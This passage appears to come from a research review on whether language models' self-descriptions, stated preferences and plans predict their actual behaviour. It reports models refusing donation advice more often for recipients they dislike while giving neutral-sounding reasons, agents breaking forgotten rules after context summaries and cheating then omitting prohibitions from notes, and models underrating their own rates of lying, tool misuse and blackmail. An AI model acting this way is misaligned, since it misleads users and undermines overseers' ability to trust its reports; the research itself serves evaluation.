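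The average gap doesn't show whether the models with the highest self-ratings for altruism also choose altruistically most often. Part of the gap may come from directly comparing two different measures, a rating on a scale and a share of choices.

### Offering models what they say they prefer

A model's answer to a single question about its values may reflect little more than the question's wording. Researchers can get a more stable measure by asking the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving a larger number of some other animal. They then give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the larger the gap between two utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the outcome with the higher utility.

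Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, calculated utilities from seven models' choices between outcomes about religions, animals, countries and government policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the calculation. By this test, the models had clear and consistent preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman next tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it preferred. They asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, supposedly for a competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without seeing which outcome had been promised for each.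 The experiment covered 8,400 pairs.

The researchers ran the same kind of comparison for other changes to the prompt. In the table, 50 percent means the change made no difference to quality.

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting work |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An added plea to do the task well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
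| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to quality for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea for good work improved quality in 25 of them, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. The models also took some account of what winning would fund, because their work got worse when the outcome was harmful. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.

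The uncertainty range for the 51.2 percent figure is 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so the experiment can't rule out a very small effect. The models may also have treated the prize as fiction. In a forum discussion of the study, *Do LLMs have desires*, a commenter notes that it is hard to write a realistic prompt about an essay competition with lives at stake. A reply points out that a more explicit prompt might reveal what the experimenters want. The result for harmful outcomes makes disbelief a less likely explanation, but a model could refuse to help a harmful cause even if it thought the cause was fictional. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of cost.

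### Where stated preferences did predict behaviour

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer match for some kinds of behaviour. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, asked five unnamed advanced models about 72 potential donation recipients. Each model chose its preferred recipient from each of the 2,556 possible pairs, and separately ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer. For every model, the ranking derived from the paired choices correlated with the direct ranking at 0.91 or 0.92.

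The researchers then asked each model which of two recipients a user should donate to, in new queries that didn't show its earlier answers. The recommendations closely followed the model's stated preferences, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When they asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

Stated preferences also predicted refusals. Models often declined to recommend a donation, so the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times and counted the attempts needed to get an answer. Models refused more often when they preferred the recipient less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 between a recipient's preference rank and the number of attempts. A user would have no way to know about this pattern, since each refusal could look like a general policy against giving such advice.

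The models' reasons for refusing also varied with the recipient. For the recipients they liked most, three of the five models said in 96 to 99 percent of refusals that donating was a personal decision. For those they liked least, they gave this reason in 51 to 61 percent of refusals and more often said they had to stay neutral.

These are strong results, but asking which recipient a model prefers is very close to asking which one it would recommend. The prompt for pairs also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences. And if all five models prefer similar recipients, a baseline built from the other four might predict a model's advice nearly as well as its own stated preferences do.

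Preferences had much less effect on how well the models did their tasks. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. Even in the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred.

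The researchers also tried longer tasks in which the models could run code and search the web, including 16 computer security challenges. They found no significant effect of preferences, but they used only the five most and five least preferred recipients for each model, and the test was too small to detect a modest effect. *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, reports that in a similar agentic task that led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. A model might therefore give up sooner for some recipients even if its success rate on short tasks is the same for all of them.

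Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful pushes them to do a task well whoever benefits, so their preferences would have little effect on performance. If so, preferences might matter more when it is less clear what being helpful requires. They also suggest that the preferences may be associations learned from training text, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to affect how a model does a task. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

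The pattern resembles Mayhew's member of Congress who votes against a tax but makes little effort to stop it. A model that recommends its preferred charity is again stating a position, while answering more questions correctly for that charity would require something other than stating a position.

### Making models do the task they chose

In most of these studies, a model's choice had no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, criticise *Alignment Revisited* (2025) on these grounds. That study compared a model's general principles with its decisions in more detailed situations. In their example, a model is asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, and then what to do about an imaginary runaway trolley. Both choices are hypothetical, so the answers don't show what the model would do in a real one.

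Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. In one experiment, a model chose whether to alphabetize 40 words or 80, and had to produce the sorted list in the same reply. Other versions involved creative work, such as writing crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required outputs of the same length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious tasks. This difference was larger in more capable models.

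A second experiment asked models which of two questions they would answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. To write the others, the researchers let models write about whatever they liked, then made up questions that would lead to similar text. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every kind of ordinary question, so what models wrote when they had a free choice helped predict which questions they chose later.

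Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. With other features equal, a model would choose the alternative about 86 percent of the time. This estimate depends on the models' own labels for the questions, and the models agreed only moderately on those labels.

In the third experiment, models chose between realistic work tasks from different occupations. They tended to prefer professional and technical work to real estate. The researchers stopped each reply after 300 tokens to save money, but they didn't tell the models this before the choice.

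This design measures behaviour better than a hypothetical question does. Sorting 80 words would take a person time, but it is unclear whether it burdens a model in any similar way. Wang and colleagues used the length of the output as a stand-in for effort. They also didn't compare the models' choices with separate self-descriptions, so their results don't establish whether a model that claims not to mind tedious work will avoid it. Testers could easily extend the experiment by also asking the model whether it minds such work.

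### Explaining the mismatch

Broad traits predict single actions poorly in people too, so Han and colleagues might have found a closer match by asking about the specific acts. This explanation fits Contreras's results less well, because raters judged each model on several replies to varied requests, which made the measure of behaviour nearly as broad as the questionnaire. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead built each scenario from the statement it tested, and the models' ratings still predicted their advice poorly.

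Faulty measures of behaviour could also hide a real connection. Contreras tried to measure guardedness by counting words that signal refusal, but human raters tended to find models with higher counts less guarded (a correlation of −0.42). A study that relied on that count alone would not have tested the self-reports against guardedness. Contreras also estimated how reliable the human ratings were and corrected the correlations for rating errors. Four of the five remained between −0.18 and 0.26, so random error in the ratings is unlikely to explain the weak results. The 20 requests may still have missed situations in which the models' self-descriptions were more accurate.

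A model's choices may not match its preferences because it can make mistakes when choosing. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated both preferences and the precision of decisions in three games that set a player's own gain against the interests of others. Models with no assigned character seemed to give more weight to others and the environment in separate preference tests than in the games. However, their choices in one game helped predict their choices in another, so the preference tests missed part of a consistent pattern of behaviour.

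Training may also shape how models describe themselves more than how they act. Han and colleagues' comparison of models before and after training is consistent with this. When they assigned characters to models, the models' self-descriptions changed but their behaviour mostly stayed the same. However, they assigned these characters only through prompts. Training copies of one model to describe themselves differently, then comparing what they do, would give stronger evidence.

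Contreras suggests that training puts more weight on appearing careful than on appearing brief, so models describe themselves as careful regardless of how cautiously they behave. This could explain why self-reports were more accurate for verbosity than for guardedness. It doesn't easily explain why Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than other models. Developers also train models not to refuse harmless requests, and a model could learn to describe itself as relaxed about requests it still handles cautiously.

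## Does a stated intention still predict behaviour in a separate conversation?

Han and colleagues gave models a personality questionnaire in one conversation and the behavioural tests in another. The answers predicted little of the behaviour, perhaps because the questions were too broad, or because the model could no longer see its answers when it acted. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by several of the same researchers, tested these two explanations separately. Eleven models did four tasks after answering either a personality questionnaire or questions about the task itself. They answered either in the same conversation as the task or in a different one.

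### Asking about one particular act

The questions about the task follow the theory of planned behaviour, which psychologists use to predict what people will deliberately do. In this theory, the immediate cause of an act is the intention to perform it. *The utility of the integrated behavior change model* describes three things that shape this intention: the person's attitude (whether they think the act is a good idea), the subjective norm (how much social pressure they feel) and perceived behavioural control (how easy they expect the act to be).

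Under the theory of planned behaviour, a question meant to predict an act should match it in target, action, context and time. For example, *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* notes that "I intend to register as an organ donor this year" is a much better predictor of who will register than "I support organ donation". Individual studies support this rule, but according to *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, reviews that pool many studies have yet to test it.

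The human benchmark is a correlation of about 0.47 between intentions and behaviour. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices* found a similar correlation, 0.45, for what people eat. Correlations of this size explain only about a fifth of the variation in behaviour, so many people don't do what they intend. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of vaccination in Hong Kong, cites an estimate that about 47 percent of people who intend to act don't. It also cites a review of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large changes in intentions produced only small-to-medium changes in behaviour.

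### When the answers stay in view

The four tasks were versions of ones Han and colleagues had used: the card game, the moral dilemma in which someone disagrees with the model (sycophancy), the confidence ratings (honesty) and the stereotyped associations (implicit bias).

Before each task, the model answered questions about one of two policies. For sycophancy, the policies were relying on independent judgement and deferring when uncertain. The researchers did not tell the model to act on its answers. They then scored how well its behaviour fitted the policy in the questions.

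Within one conversation, answers and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 on the first three tasks, close to the human benchmark. Including implicit bias, where the correlation was negative, lowered the average to 0.25. Personality traits barely predicted behaviour. Their best correlations on the first three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, and only three of 88 separate correlations were statistically significant, two of them in the wrong direction.

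The comparison with people is loose, because the human figure describes differences between people, while the 0.40 describes differences between runs of the same model. The comparison with personality traits also favoured the specific questions. Those questions named a policy, and the researchers gave higher scores to behaviour that fitted it, whereas the personality questionnaire included no policy. They chose this design to test the value of being specific, but naming a policy in a question can also give the model a hint to follow it.

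### When the answers are out of view

The table compares the two arrangements. The last two columns show the correlations between the two arrangements, one for a model's answers and one for its behaviour.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Stability of answers | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
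| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

When the model stated its intention in a separate conversation, the link between intention and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. The link was already weak in the card game, and the drop there could be due to chance.

A model's stated intention could match its behaviour within one conversation for two reasons. The earlier text may steer the behaviour, which psychologists call priming, or both may come from a tendency the model acquired in training. Moving the questionnaire to a separate conversation should change the behaviour only if priming is involved.

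The sycophancy results are consistent with priming. Right after answering questions about independent judgement, the models almost never gave way to the person who disagreed. In a fresh conversation, several of the same models gave way 75 to 100 percent of the time, although their answers to the questionnaire had changed much less. A tester who asked a model about sycophancy and then tested for it in the same conversation would therefore find far less of it than users would meet. According to *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022), people's intentions are likely to predict their behaviour better when they stay stable over time. The models' stated intentions were fairly stable, but their behaviour still changed.

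The questions, rather than the model's own answers, may have done the priming, since both stayed in the conversation. The researchers compared matched pairs of runs that differed only in the policy the questions named. Across pairs, the difference in stated intention was almost uncorrelated with the difference in sycophancy (correlation −0.02). This suggests that the policy named in the questions mattered more than how strongly the model endorsed it. A direct test would keep the questions and replace the model's answers with different ones.

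Implicit bias is consistent with a trained tendency, since the models behaved almost identically in both arrangements. The scoring could explain the negative correlation more simply than the researchers' comparison to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. If a model endorses sorting words without bias, rejects sorting them quickly by intuition, and gives the same stereotyped answers in both cases, it will score badly on the policy it endorsed and well on the one it rejected. That produces a strongly negative correlation even though the model's behaviour never changed. When the researchers used raw bias scores in matched pairs of runs, the correlation was only 0.16.

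Stable behaviour is also only limited evidence for a common cause. Training could determine what a model says about bias and, independently, how it sorts words, and both would then stay the same from one conversation to the next.

### Giving the model a character

The runs of each model differed only in settings such as the randomness of word choice, which gave the model no distinct identity that could persist between conversations. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 30 written characters, putting the same description at the start of both conversations. Models' answers became more consistent in 75 percent of the combinations of model and task, but they did not predict behaviour any better overall, and no model that had lost the link between stated intentions and behaviour regained it. The correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and the correlation for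 honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

A character description gives a model plenty of material for describing itself, but may not cover whether it should give way in an argument. Companies that give an assistant a personality should therefore not assume that it will behave more consistently because it describes itself more consistently.

### How much weight the results can bear

With only about 54 runs for each model on each task, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.44. The averages are more precise, but the correlations differ greatly between models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation across all four tasks in separate conversations. Compared with when the model's answers were in view, Haiku's correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.65 and Qwen3 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Llama's rose from 0.38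 to 0.66, which priming cannot explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a negative correlation (−0.53) even with its answers in view.

The honesty result is the best evidence that a stated intention can predict behaviour in another conversation, but it comes mainly from three models with correlations of 0.86 to 0.97. Seven of the others were at 0.15 or below, so hardly any of the models were close to the average of 0.53. The correlations also don't account for an outside baseline. All four tasks were short exercises without tools, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

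### People also react to being asked

Asking people about their intentions can change what they do. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found a small average effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In one study they describe, 26 percent of students who had been asked about their intentions reported exercising two months later, compared with 14 percent of those who had not been asked. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the explanations they examined, such as that the question brings an attitude to mind or that people feel uncomfortable acting against what they said. In a commentary with the same title, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point out that their own review reached a different conclusion, and they consider the case for using such questions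 in public health limited.

The effect on sycophancy was much larger than this, but it lasted only as long as the conversation. Unlike a student, who can remember a question about exercise for two months, a model in a new session has no record of the questionnaire.

### Plans on long tasks

An agent's plan normally stays in its context while it works, so the results from a single conversation are the relevant ones, at least at first. On a long task, everything the agent reads and writes afterwards can weaken the plan's influence.

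Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which a coding agent built on one of four models tried to fix bugs in real software. Its standard instructions were to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and then check the fix. The models often departed from this plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, tended to skip reproducing the bug when the problem was easy.

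GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small also went through many of the plan's steps when their instructions contained no plan. When the instructions said to change the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. A run may therefore match a plan because of habits from training, just as a questionnaire answer and an act can match without one influencing the other.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents fill the context. They tested this by repeating the plan every five steps. All four models then fixed more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. This loss of influence is therefore probably not the main reason the other three departed from the plan.

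In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write their own plans and then work through the tasks with the plan in view. A run counted as faithful if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. On three sets of tasks, covering household chores in a simulated home, websites and software repair, 12 to 45 percent of runs were faithful, depending on the model. (The paper's summary gives 22 to 45 percent, which leaves out the lowest result.) On a fourth set, also involving websites, 42 to 68 percent were faithful.

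Agents kept to longer plans much less often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more. Some decline is inevitable because agents must carry out every step to pass the test. An agent with an 80 percent chance of carrying out each step would complete 41 percent of four-step plans and 17 percent of eight-step plans. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that agents became less likely to carry out each step as plans got longer, though few of the plans were long.

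These percentages are rough. When two people checked 100 of the household runs, they agreed with the automatic check only modestly more often than chance, and agreed with each other about as poorly. Leaving a plan can also be sensible, as when an agent that planned to search three cupboards for a mug stops once it sees the mug on the table. If a user needs the steps done in order, software can give the model one step at a time. For one model, software that split household tasks into subgoals and assigned them in turn raised the success rate from 48 to 84 percent.

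### Restrictions that disappear from the summary

When a task outgrows the context window, the harness usually has a model summarise the work so far, then replaces the original text with the summary. Developers call this compaction. Afterwards, a restriction the agent was following stays in the context only if the summary repeats it.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether models still follow a rule after a summary replaces the conversation history. The test covered seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. Each session began with a rule, continued with unrelated work and ended with a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule when it could see the whole history. When a summary replaced the history, models took the prohibited action in 30 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent in sessions that had never contained a rule.

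Models' compliance depended on whether the summary included the rule. They broke it in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it and in 38 percent of the 315 where it did not. These cases include sessions to which Chen had added material meant to crowd the rule out. Chen also edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary lacked it and never when it was restored. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule throughout a long, unsummarised history, so length alone did not cause the violations.

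Summarising the conversation raised violations by 50 percentage points for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for acts that models often refuse without being told, such as deleting a production database. A refusal that comes from training can survive the loss of the conversation, but an agent that declines a purchase only because of a rule it read may make the same purchase once that rule is lost.

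Chen's sessions were scripted, and the summaries were deliberately short. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 reduced violations from 28 to 7 percent. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied four models on tasks that could run for hours. In one task, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the existing program in new code. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

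In the runs where agents cheated, however, they began before the first summary, so losing a rule did not make them start breaking it. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may instead lead an agent to leave it out of its notes, since an agent already doing something forbidden has little reason to write down the prohibition.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before the conversation was summarised. The summaries lost 6 percent of instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building by rereading its files, but a request not to touch something may exist only in the conversation, as with Summer Yue's instruction not to delete email without approval. Salle and colleagues cite a test by Zhiqi Wang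 and colleagues, mostly on open models with smaller context windows, in which such instructions survived only about 17 percent of the time.

The harness can prevent this loss by storing the rules separately and reinserting them after every summary. In Chen's main experiment, this brought violations back to zero and added about 47 tokens to the context.

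## Can a model forecast its own behaviour better than an outsider can?

Software can put a lost rule back into an agent's context, but not a tendency that nobody has written down. A model asked in a new conversation how often it gives in to users has no earlier conversations to look back on, so its answer can be accurate only if training gave it some knowledge of how it behaves. Researchers disagree about whether models have such knowledge and whether it goes beyond what an outsider could work out.

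### The case for self-knowledge

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, proposed a test in which two models learn from the same record of how one of them behaves. If the model that produced the record is better than the other at predicting that behaviour, it must be using something that isn't in the record.

The researchers asked models to predict properties of their own responses to imaginary prompts. One task was to name the second character of what the model would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The researchers didn't ask for the response itself because a model could then simply continue the text. Models also predicted whether they would give an even number, or choose the option that brings more wealth. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

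Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time.

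In another experiment, the researchers took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it responded to other prompts too. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

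Betley and colleagues (2025) instead gave models a new tendency and then asked about it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments. In one, they trained a model on examples of choosing a 50 percent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, without ever describing the model as a risk-taker. When they later asked whether it preferred risk or safety, its answers always reflected the training. Models trained to write insecure code correctly described this tendency in 82 to 85 percent of answers, and models trained to trick users into saying a secret word correctly described theirs in 56 to 72 percent.

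A model trained to choose risk might also choose the word "risk" when a question offers it, without any knowledge of itself. This is a less convincing explanation for the secret word, which the model sometimes had to identify by writing a dictionary definition. The experiments are good evidence that a model can describe a trained tendency, but anyone who had read the training examples could presumably have described it too, so they are weak evidence that the model knows more than an observer. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the internal changes behind the two self-descriptions, as a risk-taker and as a writer of insecure code, had almost nothing in common. This suggests that models learn separate facts about themselves rather than a general ability to observe what they do.

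### Does a model have an advantage over a similar model?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that Llama's advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama could come from differences in their training data or in what each model learns easily. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related objection, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. The researchers who raised this objection found no further advantage for self-prediction after controlling for similarity. If they are right, a model very similar to Llama could have predicted Llama nearly as well as Llama did.

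*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with real access to its own state should outperform another model that has the same outside information. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to a more practical task. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked whether a specific change to the prompt would have changed what it did. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a short function returns. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

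Training on the results of such experiments made models better at predicting them. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's results as well as their own, neither predicted itself better than the other model did. Both models are small, so this result may not hold for larger ones. Binder and colleagues had also found that GPT-3.5, the weakest model they tested, had almost no advantage in predicting itself.

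### Asking about the model, or about AI in general

These experiments trained models to make predictions. *Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, mainly tested the statements models make about themselves without such training. It used nine behavioural tests and 12 model entries from six developers. Six entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning on and once with it off.

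The tests covered a wide range of behaviour:

- treating applicants differently because of their age, race or gender
- answering exam questions correctly
- giving up a correct answer when a user objects
- choosing an answer that earns more points over one the model believes is right
- lying under pressure
- misusing tools under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a demanding customer
- passing that customer to a human
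- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die

For each test, the researchers measured how often a model showed these behaviours in different situations, then compared 15 ways of forecasting the rates. They chose the settings for each method and wrote down 13 claims before scoring the forecasts on a final set of situations. Nine claims held, one held in part and three failed. One of the failures concerned models' knowledge of their own exam accuracy and misuse of tools. In the earlier data, models seemed to have special knowledge of both, with advantages of 0.17 and 0.21 in correlation, but in the final data these fell to 0.03 and −0.11.

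The table gives the average correlation between forecasts and behaviour for the main methods.

| Information given | Who the question is about, or who answers it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | A different model forecasts for it | 0.28 |
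| The exact test questions | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| None | Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model directly what it would do barely helped predict where it was more likely to misbehave. Showing it the exact questions improved the predictions, but the same model did as well when the researchers asked it about "capable AI agents in general". The difference between the two results (0.24 and 0.28) is small enough to be chance, so asking the model about itself brought no detectable gain.

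Averaging other models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors, so the resulting 0.35 makes self-knowledge look worse than it is. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time. On average, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, an advantage of only 0.02 for forecasting oneself.

A model's past behaviour was useful evidence, but the model was no better than others at using it. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, forecast better from a model's record than the model itself did. Claude Sonnet 4 might simply have been a more skilful forecaster, so the researchers also had six models forecast from their own records and from each other's. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model used its own record and 0.25 when it used another model's.

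Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn how AI assistants behave from text about them, and that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. A model's self-description would then give some idea of how AI assistants behave in general, but little about how that model differs from the others.

The strongest forecast, at 0.53, did not use the model's statements. Where nobody has measured other models, a tester can invent similar situations and watch what the model does in them. This method took the most resources, and its average correlation was only 0.14. But for blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, it reached 0.56, compared with 0.19 for asking the model directly, so a tester worried about those acts would learn more from a rough simulation.

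### Where a model had something to know

If a model can't predict its own exam accuracy better than an outsider can, that is only weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge, because models behave alike on exams. The same failure should be much stronger evidence on the airline's rules, where nearly all the reliable variation was specific to one model.

On the airline test, other models' behaviour did not help predict what a model would do (a correlation of −0.09), and the model's own forecasts reached only 0.11 even when it had seen the questions. But the model saw only how each task began, and the outcome also depended on a long exchange with a simulated customer who kept pressing for something the rules forbade. That exchange would be hard to foresee even with good self-knowledge. The test also covered only seven situations per model.

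The test of unequal treatment is better evidence. About three-quarters of its reliable variation was specific to one model, and the model could see everything that defined the situation before forecasting. The model's forecasts about itself and about AI agents in general both had a correlation of 0.26 with actual behaviour.

After accounting for other models' behaviour, the forecasts that models made about themselves while seeing the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with what they did, a small sign of something beyond common knowledge. Most of this correlation came from two behaviours, unequal treatment and giving in to users. It may reflect careful reading of the questions, which any model could do, rather than self-knowledge. Direct self-reports had a remaining correlation of 0.04, which could easily be chance.

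### Flattering forecasts

Models usually forecast better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, the rates they forecast for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average. The difference fell to 9 points when they saw the exact questions. They also forecast higher exam accuracy for themselves, so they were not just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them.

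People show a similar difference, which psychologists sometimes call the "holier than thou" effect. *I Eat Healthier Than You*, a study of food choices, notes that it can arise because people are too generous about themselves, too harsh about others, or wrong about both. Comparing each of the models' forecasts with the model's measured behaviour can show which of these errors is present. In the table, a negative number means the forecast was too low.

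| Behaviour | Forecast about itself (points) | Forecast about AI agents in general (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing tools under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | −33 | −17 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
| Giving in to a user's objection | −8 | +5 |
| Choosing points over the right answer | −2 | +31 |

Models underestimated how often AI agents in general would commit the most serious acts, and underestimated their own rate even more. On average, they predicted almost correctly how often they would choose points over the right answer, but they expected other agents to do so much more often. A model can therefore predict better behaviour from itself than from other agents and still be right about itself.

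Across all nine tests, the question about AI agents in general produced less bias than the question about the model itself, because its errors ran in both directions. The errors were no smaller, though, averaging 27 points compared with 25. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final data, so it deserves less confidence than the claims they wrote down beforehand.

The models may have been able to predict their own misbehaviour better than their stated forecasts showed. The six smaller models forecast almost no tool misuse, either by themselves or by any other model the researchers named. Describing a test more explicitly could also lower a model's forecast of its own misbehaviour. One Gemini model forecast that it would choose points over the right answer 75 percent of the time, but lowered this to zero when the description made clear that it would be picking a wrong answer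 for points.

The researchers looked for hidden knowledge using a survey method designed for embarrassing questions. They gave a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would engage in, then asked again without the sensitive behaviour on the list. The difference between the two counts gives an estimate for that behaviour without the model having to admit to it. They tried this with the smaller models on four tests, and the estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. This makes simple embarrassment a less likely explanation, though a model that consistently misreported its behaviour could produce the same result.

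### Do more capable models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar compared larger and smaller models on four tests that didn't involve long tasks. The correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the larger models, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17. The true improvement could therefore be several times the average self-report correlation of 0.04. Across all 12 entries, more capable models tended to give more accurate self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few models this could be chance.

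Where the larger models improved, they seem to have become better at working out what an AI assistant would do with a given question, rather than what they in particular would do. Turning on reasoning improved forecasts from the exact questions for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it improved their forecasts from the question about AI agents in general even more. The larger models' forecasts also matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

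The comparison leaves out the longer tasks because some of the larger models rarely misbehaved in them. Those models may have recognised that they were being tested. If so, neither their good behaviour nor their forecasts would show much about what they do in ordinary use.

### Training a model on its own record

Models don't seem to learn much about themselves in ordinary training, but a developer could measure a model's behaviour and train the model to report the results. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They first measured how much more often each model agreed with a statement when answering "yes" endorsed a behaviour than when answering "no" did. This difference varies a lot between models, so it is a good test of knowledge about a particular model.

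Training improved Llama 3.3 70B's forecasts on this narrow task. For 40 categories of questions left out of the training, the correlation between its forecasts and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But training also changed the behaviour. Llama's measured differences moved by about 27 percentage points, while those of Gemma 4 31B moved by only 5. The researchers conclude that the trained Llama's forecasts partly described its behaviour before the training.

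They call this a fixed-point problem. Suppose a model gives in to users 40 percent of the time and a developer trains it to say "40 percent". The training happens to make it firmer, so it now gives in 25 percent of the time and its new self-description is wrong. The developer can return to the original model and train it to say "25 percent", but this version might give in 30 percent of the time. In symbols, if *f*(*x*) is how often the model gives in after training to report a rate of *x*, the developer needs a value for which

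*f*(*x*) = *x*.

Repeating the process may lead to such a value, particularly if each round of training changes the behaviour only slightly, as with Gemma. The researchers ran only one round.

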